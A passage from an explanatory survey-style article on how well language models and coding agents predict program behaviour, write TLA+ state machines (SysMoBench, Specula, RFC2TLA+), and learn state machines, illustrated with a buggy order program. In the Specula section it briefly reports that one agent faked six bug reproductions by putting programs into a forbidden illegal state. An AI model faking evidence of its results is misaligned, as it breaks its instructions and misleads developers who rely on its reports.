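| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

The models score similarly on short inputs but differ widely on intermediate state. Accuracy also depends heavily on reasoning. With reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 46.2% of the short outputs and 7.8% of the states inside loops.

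The drop from left to right could have causes other than models losing track as a run gets longer. A longer input can also lead to different branches and larger numbers, and a state answer is right only if every variable in it is right. Some programs were too hard for almost every model. For one routine from a library for analysing networks, the best model got 6 of 120 questions right and the others got none.

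A wrong prediction can also come from an arithmetic mistake. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested four older reasoning models on 427 pieces of code, and they predicted 85% to 98% of the results correctly. Giving the models a calculation tool corrected 58% of the failures caused by computation errors. Questions like the ones for B are better for finding misunderstandings of a program because they need no arithmetic beyond counting to two.

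### Predicting the program that should have been there

Language models have sometimes predicted what a program should do instead of what it does. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected subtly wrong programs that language models had written. They showed other models a program and an input, without saying what the program was for. When the program gave a wrong result on that input, the models often predicted the result a correct program would have given, and some predicted it more often than the actual result.

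Gu and colleagues also asked models to judge whether programs of this kind were correct. Three of the four models they highlight were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time, and was also much better at predicting what the faulty programs did. This fits the idea that detection and prediction go together, but the comparison covers only a few models from 2023, and GPT-4 was better than the others at most tasks.

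*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) counts such mistakes by making a small change to a program, asking a model separately for the output of each version, and recording how often the model gives the other version's output. An ordinary mistake would rarely produce exactly that output. For the order program, the two versions would be the faulty shop and the repaired one. A model that predicted one refund for pay, refund, refund in the faulty shop would be giving the repaired shop's output.

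### Do models that predict well also repair well?

The best evidence comes from Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*. They gave 832 real bugs from Java projects to three models working without tools. In one task, the models saw the faulty functions and the failing tests, predicted which lines those tests would run, and wrote a repair. In another, they had to pick out the failing tests from a larger set and write a repair. The table compares the F1 of the predictions when the repair passed the developers' tests and when it didn't.

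| Model | Lines run, repair passed | Lines run, repair failed | Failing tests, repair passed | Failing tests, repair failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.607 | 0.214 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.866 | 0.767 | 0.445 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.482 | 0.195 |

(The second column leaves out repairs that didn't compile or ran out of time.)

Every model predicted more accurately where it also repaired better, but for line predictions the difference is modest, and for Sonnet 4.5 it is tiny. Cai and colleagues also found many accurate predictions paired with failed repairs, and inaccurate predictions paired with repairs that passed.

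The gap is much larger for failing tests. One possible reason is that a test fails only where the program departs from its specification, so picking out the failing tests requires knowing what is wrong, whereas most of the lines a test runs are ordinary. The scoring also contributes. When a bug had too many tests for one prompt, Cai and colleagues split them up, and the model had to produce a passing repair for every part that contained a failing test. Having many tests therefore made it harder both to repair a bug and to identify its failing tests.

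The same problem affects the whole comparison, because Cai and colleagues don't compare bugs of equal difficulty. A short function with one branch is easy both to predict and to repair. We also can't tell whether predicting first helps the models repair bugs. They repaired 37% to 56% of the bugs when they first predicted lines, and 21% to 26% when they only wrote a repair, but in the second case they hadn't seen the failing tests.

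Daxerer and colleagues tested bug finding with models that are close to perfect on CRUXEval, using 144 short Python programs into which they put 610 one-line faults. Without running any code, agents built on Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults, and 96.7% to 99.9% after the researchers rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour. On short programs with a precise description, the weakness that Haroon and colleagues saw in older models has almost disappeared. However, the prompt said that there was exactly one bug, so the test couldn't show whether the agents would report bugs in correct code.

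Models have thus become better at both predicting what programs will do and finding bugs, but they have also improved at nearly everything else over the same period. There is little evidence that one skill depends on the other.

### Training a model on recorded runs

If models repair bugs poorly because they can't predict what a program will do, teaching them to predict should improve repair. Meta's Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025) allows a partial test of this. Meta trained the 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of Python programs as they ran, which it collected for more than 120 million functions. The recordings show each line of code with the local variables before and after it runs. The model correctly predicts 94.3% of the outputs in CRUXEval.

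*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment in which Meta trained a smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, with and without the Python recordings. Adding the recordings raised its score on CRUXEval, which tests prediction, from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repair on 500 real issues from Python projects, did not improve, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. The experiment covers only one small model, and Meta measured repair only after a further round of training, which may have hidden some of the effect.

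The recordings also leave out global variables and anything the program does to the outside world. In the order program, the money and the parcels are in the outside world, so a model could predict the recording of a second refund perfectly without representing the failure.

### Looking for the state inside the model

Testing a model's predictions can expose gaps in its understanding, but it doesn't show how the model reached the correct ones. Some researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a particular fact from these activations. For the order program, an evaluator could record the activations after each call in many sequences, train a probe to identify the order's label, and test the probe on new sequences.

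In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard had a small language model write programs to match examples of inputs and outputs. As the model wrote, they ran the unfinished program to get its true state and trained a probe to recover that state from the model's activations.

However, the probe might compute the label itself. If the activations merely record that the calls so far were pay, refund and ship, a powerful enough probe could learn the shop's rules and work out the label from those calls. One control is to keep the same activations, recalculate the labels as if `ship()` and `refund()` had swapped meanings, and train a new probe on the new labels. If the probes were doing all the computation, they should predict both sets of labels about equally well. If the real labels are predicted more accurately, the model must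 have done part of the computation. Jin and Rinard used a control of this type and found that the real meanings were easier to recover.

Real code makes this harder. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to read the final value of a variable from four code models. The probes did no better than guessing among the values shown in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. On three of the models, the probes were 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among all the values in the vocabulary, but that is a weaker baseline because the right value often appears in the prompt.

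A state that a probe can read may still play no part in the model's answer, because later steps may ignore it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Wang-Lin and colleagues did with the signal that made a model report more bugs. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) instead transfers the model's internal state to a prompt without the code and checks whether the rest of the model can still produce the answer.

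A failed probe is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a program. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), a model was good at working out the values of variables in simple programs, yet the best probe recovered only 30.87% of the values and 8.90% of the complete states. The model seems to have followed only the variables that mattered for the question, as people do when they trace a single value through a long function.

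In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), probes of agents at work nevertheless distinguished code that would pass all its tests from code that wouldn't. Given one example of each, the best probe would rank the passing code higher 83% of the time. The probe may partly be detecting how hard the task is, since agents succeed more often on easy tasks.

### Why not just run the code?

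An agent with a working copy of the program can run `refund()` twice and see the output instead of predicting it. A low score on predicting exact values therefore matters less for such an agent than for a model that can't run the program.

However, agents seem to gain less from running code than one might expect. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 200 issues from SWE-bench. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 resolved 64% when it could run code freely and 63% when it couldn't run the project or its tests. The restriction also cut the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by more than half. These issues have been public for years, so the models may have remembered some of the repairs. But the third agent, which used an older model whose training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared, also did equally well under both conditions, though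 it resolved only 10%.

This is partly because a run helps only if it's the right one. Only 48.8% of the runs in which agents tried to reproduce a bug gave them information they could act on. Of the two commercial agents' failed repairs, 81% to 100% had passed the checks the agents chose to run.

B would make this mistake if it tested its patched `refund()` only with the sequence pay, refund, refund. An agent that could predict what `ship()` does to a refunded order would know which sequence to try next. In larger programs, where nobody can try every sequence, prediction is mainly useful for choosing which ones to run.

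Agents already show some judgment about when to run code. When Daxerer and colleagues made running code optional, Qwen 3.8 ran more code on the faults where running code helped most. Telling the agents to gather evidence from running code before they answered improved their results by at most 0.6 percentage points over optional tools, and used 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens as giving them no tools.

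Prediction also lets an agent notice when a result is surprising. If A had written down that two requests a week apart would produce one refund, the second refund would have counted against its theory instead of seeming to confirm it.

*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to make such forecasts. Before each action, the agent predicts whether the check it is about to run will pass and says whether it trusts the prediction. A trusted forecast gains α if it is right and loses γ if it is wrong, with γ = αq/(1 − q). If the forecast is right with probability p, trusting it gains pα − (1 − p)γ on average, which is positive only when p is greater than q. With q at 80%, one wrong trusted forecast cancels out four right ones. Declining to trust a forecast carries a small fixed penalty, so the agent can't avoid losses by never trusting its forecasts.

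Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during training. The trained 32-billion-parameter model resolved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 points more than a model with comparable training but no forecasts. This is a better result than Meta's small model got from recorded runs, perhaps because these agents practised on the consequences of their own actions. But the forecasts also allowed the model to be rewarded at many individual steps, while the other model was rewarded only for the final result. The more frequent feedback alone could have produced some of the gain.

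## Can a model write down the state machine of a real system?

Predictions test a mental model one question at a time. An evaluator can also test the whole model at once by giving a language model a program's code and asking it to write down the program's state machine. The answer specifies what every action does in every state, and a computer can compare this with what the real program does.

Before building SysMoBench, a benchmark for this task, its developers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. The servers stay in agreement by following Raft, a published protocol in which they elect a leader that decides the order of all changes. Claude's description ran without errors and looked polished, but it had very little to do with etcd. Claude had reproduced the description of Raft from the appendix of the original Raft paper. In a May 2026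 article for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, the developers cited this result to explain why they built the benchmark.

### What a model checker does

Claude wrote its description in TLA+, a language for state machines that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to check important systems. A TLA+ description lists the variables that make up the state, their initial values and the actions. Each action has a condition for when it can happen and a rule for how it changes the variables. The author can then add invariants. In a plainer notation than TLA+'s own, the faulty order program looks like this:

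```
variables:   state, paid, refunds, parcels
at first:    state = NEW, paid = no, refunds = 0, parcels = 0

pay():       possible if state = NEW
             then state = PAID, paid = yes
ship():      possible if paid = yes
             then state = SHIPPED, parcels goes up by 1
refund():    possible if paid = yes
             then state = REFUNDED, refunds goes up by 1

invariant:   refunds is never more than 1
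```

This description leaves out the time of payment because the code only checks whether a payment time exists. It adds counters for refunds and parcels, which the program doesn't keep. The refund counter is needed to state the invariant.

A model checker is a program that searches such a description for states that break an invariant. TLC, the usual one for TLA+, starts from the initial state, tries every possible action, and does the same from each new state it reaches. In the order program, it needs to check at most eight states to find one with two refunds. It then prints the shortest sequence of actions that leads there, which is pay, refund, refund. A model checker tries every sequence up to a chosen length, including those that someone writing ordinary tests might not think of.

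But TLC checks only the description. If the description says `refund()` rejects orders that have already been refunded, but the real code accepts them, TLC will find nothing wrong, and customers can still get two refunds.

### Eleven systems and four phases

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, collected eleven real systems. The simplest are locks from an operating system, which let only one thread (one of several parts of a program running at the same time) use something at once. The largest is the code with which ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, elects a leader. It has 5,360 lines. The language model gets the source code, a list of actions to include and a list of details to leave out. The benchmark then grades its description in four phases, with weights that come from the project page, sys-intelligence's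 *SysMoBench*:

- *Syntax* (15% of the overall score): is the description valid TLA+?
- *Running* (15%): how many of its actions can TLC carry out without an error?
- *Conformance* (35%): does it agree with recordings of the real system?
- *Invariants* (35%): how many invariants written by experts does it satisfy?

A description has to get through syntax and running before it can score on the other two.

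Without the conformance phase, a description that captures none of the system's behaviour could get full marks. In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) had four Claude models use JavaScript instead of TLA+ to describe the simplest lock. All four descriptions passed the syntax, running and invariant phases. However, Haiku 4.5's description rejected every input when TLC's JavaScript counterpart explored it, so it never left its initial state. The invariants held because no thread could ever take the lock, so two threads could never hold it at once.

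### Testing one step at a time

The benchmark now measures conformance by transition validation:

1. Researchers add logging statements to the real system, run it, and record its state before and after each action.
2. They cut the recording into triples of state before, action and state after.
3. For each triple, TLC puts the description into the recorded state before and checks whether the action can lead to the recorded state after.
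4. The share of triples that match gives a pass rate for each action.

In the order program, a recording of pay, refund, refund gives three triples. The last triple starts with an order in REFUNDED that has had one refund and ends with the same order after two refunds. Agent A's state machine would reject the second refund and leave the count at one, so it fails this triple. A mistake on one triple doesn't affect later ones, because each starts from the recorded state.

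Some triples are easy to pass. In 6 of Dubray's 28 triples for the lock, a thread tries to take a lock that another thread holds, and nothing changes. A description in which nothing ever changes therefore scores 21.4%, the same as Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 both scored 50%, and Opus 4.8 scored 89.3%.

Testing triples separately can also make a description look worse than it is. Fable 5's description failed all 11 triples in which a thread releases the lock, although it releases the lock correctly when run from the initial state. The description has an extra variable that tracks what each thread is doing. The test set only the variables in the recording, so the extra variable indicated that the thread had no lock to release. Dubray calls this a modelling defect, but the failures seem due at least as much to the test. When the four models used a simpler answer format, all 40 of their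 descriptions of this lock and a small lock server passed every phase.

### Wrong or merely coarse?

The SIGOPS article examines two mistakes that Claude Sonnet made about ZooKeeper's elections. Each server collects votes from the others, and an election can go through several numbered rounds.

When a server votes again in a new round, ZooKeeper overwrites its old vote. Sonnet's description keeps both votes, a common pattern in textbooks. The description therefore enters states that the real system never enters, and any later step that counts votes can go wrong.

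Sonnet also mishandled messages from later rounds. When a real server in round 1 gets a message from round 2, it first moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet merged these two steps into a single condition that lets a server process a message only if the message's round is no later than the server's own. A round 1 server in Sonnet's description therefore can't process the round 2 message, so the description leaves out states that the real system enters in every election round.

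The article attributes this mistake to merging two steps into one, but merging them isn't necessarily wrong. A single action that moved the server to round 2 and processed the message would be a coarse description, one that leaves out the moment in between but implies nothing false. Sonnet's description is wrong because it implies that the server gets stuck.

The order program also has a useful coarse description with only two states, unpaid and paid, plus the counters. `pay()` works only in the unpaid state, and `ship()` and `refund()` work only in the paid state. This description correctly predicts whether the program will accept a call in all twelve cases, and TLC would find the double refund in it. Agent A's state machine is more detailed, with four states, but it is wrong in three cases.

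A test that compares labels could still fail the two-state description, which has no labels for SHIPPED or REFUNDED. A blog post about the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), raises the question of whether conformance scores reward line-by-line translation over good abstraction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a description coarser than the recordings can fail. They reduce the problem by telling the language model what to include, so the benchmark doesn't test the model's ability to make that choice, which the blog post describes as the hardest part of writing TLA+.

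### Scores on locks and on distributed systems

The original experiments used four models from 2025 and graded the best of five attempts. For the simplest lock, conformance was between 80% and 100%. For etcd, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote valid TLA+ from the source code and task description, and its conformance was 7.7%.

By May 2026, according to SIGOPS, nearly all leading models wrote valid TLA+. They averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. Invariant scores ranged from 16% to 81%, and Gemini 3.1 scored highest. Nearly every model did well on the simple locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25% overall on RedisRaft and CURP, two systems that keep copies of data consistent across servers. Under the benchmark's standard weights, syntax and running together are worth up to 30%, so a model can score 25% without any conformance.

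The 2025 models' descriptions violated 41.9% of the statements that something must eventually happen, such as every thread releasing its lock, but only 8.3% of the statements that something bad must never happen. This fits the Haiku example, since a description in which too little happens is unlikely to reach a bad state.

Newer models still do poorly on the larger systems when given only one attempt. Dubray used the simpler format to test Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on etcd. None of the models' 20 descriptions passed every phase, although a handwritten description matched all 97 triples.

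The models did much better on a system that resembles our order program. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) tested them on the card-payment software from the author's restaurant. The software has nine states and ten actions. In the simplest format, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 matched all 101 triples in each of five attempts, while Sonnet 4.6 averaged 99.4% and Haiku 4.5 averaged 95.8%. All the misses involved special rules outside the program's main table of transitions. One rule treats a partial payment as a decline, even though the card company has approved it. In one attempt, Sonnet copied the table perfectly and missed only a rule that overrides it.

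The payment code was probably easier to describe than etcd, because Claude had written it as an explicit state machine in the first place.

### Scoring agents A, B and C

We can score our three agents the same way, with one triple for each of the twelve cells in the order table. The recorded state includes the number of refunds and parcels. For calls made one at a time, A's state machine matches the shop's rules, and B's differs only in letting `refund()` pay out again.

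| State machine | pay() | ship() | refund() | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Agent B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Agent C | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 (100%) |

A scores 75%, and its only misses are the three cells where the program breaks the rules. The pass rates for each action are more useful than the total because they show that A and B are both wrong about `ship()`.

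TLC would find no double refund in A's state machine. In B's and C's, it would find the sequence pay, refund, refund. If we then made `refund()` accept only orders in PAID or SHIPPED, TLC would find no double refund in B's state machine, but in C's it would find the sequence pay, refund, ship, refund.

The benchmark's overall score would still put A first. Suppose all three descriptions are valid TLA+ and run without errors, and the only invariant is the limit of one refund. A's description satisfies the invariant because it is wrong about the program, while B's and C's violate it because they include the bug. With the standard weights, A gets 91%, C gets 65% and B gets 59%. This isn't a problem if the real system satisfies the invariants, as the benchmark generally assumes. But Cheng and colleagues note that if a description fully conforms to the code, a violated invariant indicates a bug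 in the code, so the overall score can reward the wrong agent in a test of bug finding.

The results also depend on what the researchers record. If they record only ordinary purchases, which never reach the faulty cells, all three agents score 100%. The SIGOPS team's recordings of one lock had a similar gap, with no triples for one action because the test run never used it. An agent that could choose its own calls to the program might fill such gaps.

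A recording may also leave out part of the state. If it contains only the order's label, which a second refund doesn't change, A and B both match 11 of 12 triples. Real recordings of Raft also leave out state. The team replaces the log of changes with its length and a number from its last entry, so it has to relax the check by hand for actions that read entries in the middle of the log.

A model that matches the recordings perfectly may still not match the real system. Dubray recorded the restaurant's software while it ran against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company. The software looked for the number of an existing payment in a particular field of the company's reply, and the emulator put it there. The company's real test system put it elsewhere, so some of the software's recovery code could never run.

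### From state machines to bugs

The SysMoBench team is more optimistic about agents than about models that answer directly. According to SIGOPS, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already have "strong ability" in describing real systems, and the team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks on the benchmark for conformance and invariants.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) first collects invariants from the code, its documentation and old bug reports, and has to cite evidence for each. It then writes a state machine, compares it with recordings of the real system, and repairs the state machine until the two agree. TLC searches the repaired state machine for violations, and Specula tries to reproduce each one in the real program.

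Citing evidence helps keep the model from reciting a textbook, the problem that started the project. In standard Raft, a change counts as committed only when most servers have written it to permanent storage. MongoDB, a database that uses a variant of Raft, can be configured to count a change as committed once most servers hold it in memory. Specula found this in the history of MongoDB's code and used a weaker invariant. With the textbook invariant, it would have reported a deliberate design choice as a bug.

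Specula's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Specula repairs its state machine until it passes much the same kinds of test that the benchmark uses. Matching the recordings is also easier than describing the system correctly, because transition validation checks that the description allows what the real program did, but not that it forbids what the program can't do. One agent, describing how a server in the database Kudu receives log entries, matched a recording by letting the server always overwrite the end of its log. The real server does this only if the entries conflict. TLC exposed the mistake by finding that, under this description, a delayed message could delete an entry the servers had already agreed on.

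Specula had to repair its state machine for all 48 systems and its invariants for 36 of them. Of the violations it tried to reproduce in the real programs, 47.5% were real bugs and 48.8% came from mistakes in the state machine or the invariants. Until Specula ran the code, then, a violation found by TLC was about as likely to be a false alarm as a real bug.

Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89 to developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. TLC found 200 of the bugs, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and describing the code. Half of the routes to a bug had nine steps or fewer. One bug was in libgomp, a library that lets C programs run several threads at once. If a task finished at the wrong moment, every thread could wait forever. The bug had been there for about five years, and ordinary tests had missed it because they rarely produced that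 timing. Specula triggered it every time by adding a pause at the right place.

Cheng and colleagues say Specula has no false positives because it reproduces the violations it reports. But reproducing a violation shows only that the program broke an invariant. Developers still have to decide whether the program was supposed to satisfy it.

State machines can also help find payment bugs. Dubray's state machine for the restaurant's software also covered the customer, the staff and the payment company. TLC found a sequence of events that charges a customer twice. The software declines a payment that is still active on the card terminal, the customer taps the card anyway, and a member of staff starts a second payment that also succeeds. The restaurant's records show only one of the two charges.

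### Do better state machines find more bugs?

The *Specula* paper comes closest to measuring this. Cheng and colleagues used the benchmark's method to score state machines for five systems. They compared Specula, run on three Claude models, against Claude Code, run on Opus 4.8 with and without standard TLA+ tools.

| Agent | Conformance | Overall score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 62 |
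| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 93% | 10 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Claude Code alone | 70% | 81% | 2 |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 47% | 0 |

Claude Code's 70% is well above the 46% average for models in May, though they were tested on different systems. This supports the claim that ordinary coding agents are good at writing down a system's state machine, but they found almost no bugs.

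The agents with better state machines found more bugs, but the table doesn't show that better state machines were the reason. Specula also checks more invariants, and it makes smaller state machines for situations where bugs seem likely, such as a leader change during a read. It runs longer as well, for example 157 minutes on MongoDB compared with 15 for Claude Code alone. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are weaker than Opus 4.8 at most tasks, including reading code and reproducing bugs. Sonnet 4.6 faked six reproductions by putting the program into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

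None of these studies isolated the effect of the state machine, which would require changing only its accuracy while keeping the invariants, search time and language model the same. There is also some evidence that an inaccurate state machine can be good enough to reveal bugs, since the much weaker language models in the original *SysMoBench* paper wrote state machines that reproduced known bugs in five systems.

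### State machines from written rules

In *RFC2TLA+*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) started from written rules rather than code. The rules were RFCs, the documents that define how computers communicate on the internet, for example when they send email. For our shop, this approach would produce a state machine of the rules, which we could compare with C's state machine of the code to find the three faulty cells. Ding and colleagues instead looked for faults in the rules themselves.

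The system has GPT-5.1 read a document three times, extracting first the states, then the transitions and finally the invariants. A program checks each addition, for example to make sure that a transition refers only to states that exist. Another program converts the result into TLA+, and TLC searches it for violations and deadlocks, which are states in which nothing more can happen.

On 14 protocols, the system averaged an F1 of 0.97 for states and 0.61 for transitions against state machines made by people. An earlier method scored 0.49 and 0.21. Transitions are harder because they require knowing when each action is possible and what it changes. Our three agents' answers likewise all include the four labels and differ only on what the calls do.

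Some of the apparent errors come from mistakes in the human state machines used as the reference. The one for NNTP, a protocol for reading newsgroups, has 16 transitions and puts the commands in a fixed order, although the document allows any order. GPT-5.1 found 201 transitions, many of which were counted as mistakes because the reference lacked them. The human state machine for TCP, which carries most internet traffic, also leaves out one way of closing a connection.

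Ding and colleagues then planted two types of fault in the documents. They either removed sentences about a server's replies, which should cause a deadlock, or added a way around a required step such as logging in. With three attempts at each altered document, the system found 69 of 84 planted faults. It usually missed a fault because GPT-5.1 hadn't included the altered rule or hadn't extracted an invariant strong enough to expose it. The original documents passed without an error in 36 of 42 attempts, and some of the six failures came from rules that really were vague.

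A model that knows a protocol from its training data may describe the correct version and miss the planted fault. The models tested by Gu and colleagues made a similar mistake when they predicted the output of a correct program instead of the faulty one. Ding and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 invent three protocols. The system found 16 of 18 faults (89%) in these, compared with 82% in the real ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that memory makes faults in real protocols harder to find, but with only 18 attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

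A test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a clearer example of a model correcting what it reads. In an altered version of BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routing information, each side had to receive a certain message before it could send one, so neither could ever start. DeepSeek's state machine let them start, so TLC found no deadlock.

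## Can an agent work out an unknown state machine by experiment?

In SysMoBench, the models had the source code and could translate it line by line. A tester often has only the running product. The tester can call `refund()` and see whether the shop pays out, but can't read the function's code to see what it checks. An agent in this position has to work out the state machine from the program's responses.

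### When are two states the same?

A tester without the code can't see the program's variables, so they need to define state using only the program's responses. Two histories of actions lead to the same state if every sequence of later actions would get the same responses after either one. This definition underlies the Myhill–Nerode theorem. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that a finite state machine can describe a system's yes-or-no behaviour if and only if the definition sorts all histories into finitely many groups. The smallest such machine has one state for each group.

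Suppose the tester of the faulty order program sees only whether the shop accepts or refuses each call. The coarse description from the previous section, with only the states unpaid and paid, already predicts all these responses. No call makes a paid order unpaid again, so PAID, SHIPPED and REFUNDED give identical responses however long the tester continues. Judged this way, the program has only two states. (Seeing the new label after each accepted call wouldn't help, because `ship()` always produces SHIPPED and `refund()` always produces REFUNDED.)

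The shop's rules need four states, since for any two of them there is a call that one accepts and the other refuses. The defect is that the program merges three of these states. In each of the three faulty cells, it accepts a call that it should accept only in another of the merged states. Merging is harmless when the rules treat the states alike, for example if the program doesn't record whether a customer paid by card or by bank transfer.

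### Good next steps, bad maps

Vafa, Chen and colleagues used this definition in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) to test what neural networks learn about the world. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each set of directions contained a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. The state was the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

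Almost all the predicted turns were legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore added two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two routes to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal from only one of them. The table gives the scores for three sets of training routes, where 1 is perfect.

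| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers drew a map from the routes produced by the network trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time, but only 69% of the time when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones. These detours affected the network trained on random routes much less.

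Vafa and colleagues also tested language models, all of them now old, on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for compression. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 40%, but its results list 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.

Agents A and B would fail a compression test on the faulty shop. Both expect `ship()` to succeed for a paid order and fail for a refunded one, but the program treats the two orders identically. An evaluator could detect the failure by asking each agent which calls the shop will accept after "pay" and after "pay, refund", without asking it to explain the bug.

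In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how networks apply what they have learned to new tasks. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the forces acting on them. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics from the orbits, it should have learned this new task easily. Instead, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

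In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal next moves. This shortcut causes errors because those boards may have different legal moves a few turns later. It causes none in the faulty shop, because PAID, SHIPPED and REFUNDED behave the same on the next call and on every later one.

### A wrong map or a lost driver?

Later work suggests that the training caused some of these failures. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made three changes, one of which limited the network's input to the most recent positions. With all three, a transformer did learn Newtonian forces. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network trained on the Manhattan rides to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reports a map closer to the real one.

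Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, challenge the conclusion about Manhattan. They looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activations at least 90% of the time. The network made illegal turns mostly because the signal for the taxi's current position became weak or noisy, especially late in a ride and far from the destination. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

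A low compression score therefore doesn't prove that the map is wrong. But this defence applies only to networks trained on random routes. In the two trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% and 17% of intersections that reliably, so the original verdict seems right for those networks.

The same ambiguity affects tests of bug finders. An agent that mispredicts the twelfth call to our shop may misunderstand the rules, or it may have lost track of the order's state. An evaluator can separate the two by giving the agent the order's current state and asking only about the next call. SysMoBench checks written state machines in much the same way.

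### Learning a machine by asking questions

In the taxi tests, the researchers chose which sequences to compare. An agent exploring a product has to choose its own, and computer scientists have studied how to do this well since long before language models. The best-known method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner can ask two kinds of question:

- A *membership query* asks for the yes-or-no answer to one sequence of actions.
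- An *equivalence query* submits a complete state machine. The learner finds out either that the machine is right or that it gives the wrong answer for some sequence, called a counterexample.

We can work through L* by hand on the faulty shop, using only `pay()` and `refund()`. In each membership query, we check whether the shop would accept a refund after a given sequence of calls.

1. L* asks about the empty sequence. The answer is no, and this is the first state.
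2. It tries each call from there. After "refund" the answer is still no, so the order seems to be in the same state. After "pay" the answer is yes, so L* adds a second state.
3. It tries each call from the second state. After "pay, pay" and "pay, refund" the answer is yes, so neither leads anywhere new.
4. Every call now leads to a known state. L* submits a machine in which `pay()` moves the order from the first state to the second and nothing leads back. The machine is correct.

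This took five membership queries and one equivalence query. The last membership query uncovered the double refund by showing that the shop would accept another refund after "pay, refund". L* found the bug without a theory of it, because it tries every call from every state it has identified. But nothing in L* marks the shop's answer as wrong, so a tester would have to compare it with the shop's rules.

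The repaired shop takes more work to learn. After "pay, refund" the answer is now no, the same as for a new order, so L* builds a machine in which a refund makes the order new again. It submits this machine and gets the counterexample "pay, refund, pay". In that machine, the customer has paid again and could get another refund, but the real shop refuses payment for a refunded order. L* adds a second question to its table to tell refunded orders from new ones.

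| Calls so far | Refund possible now? | Refund possible after one more `pay()`? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | yes | NEW |
| refund | no | yes | NEW |
| pay | yes | yes | PAID |
| pay, pay | yes | yes | PAID |
| pay, refund | no | no | REFUNDED |

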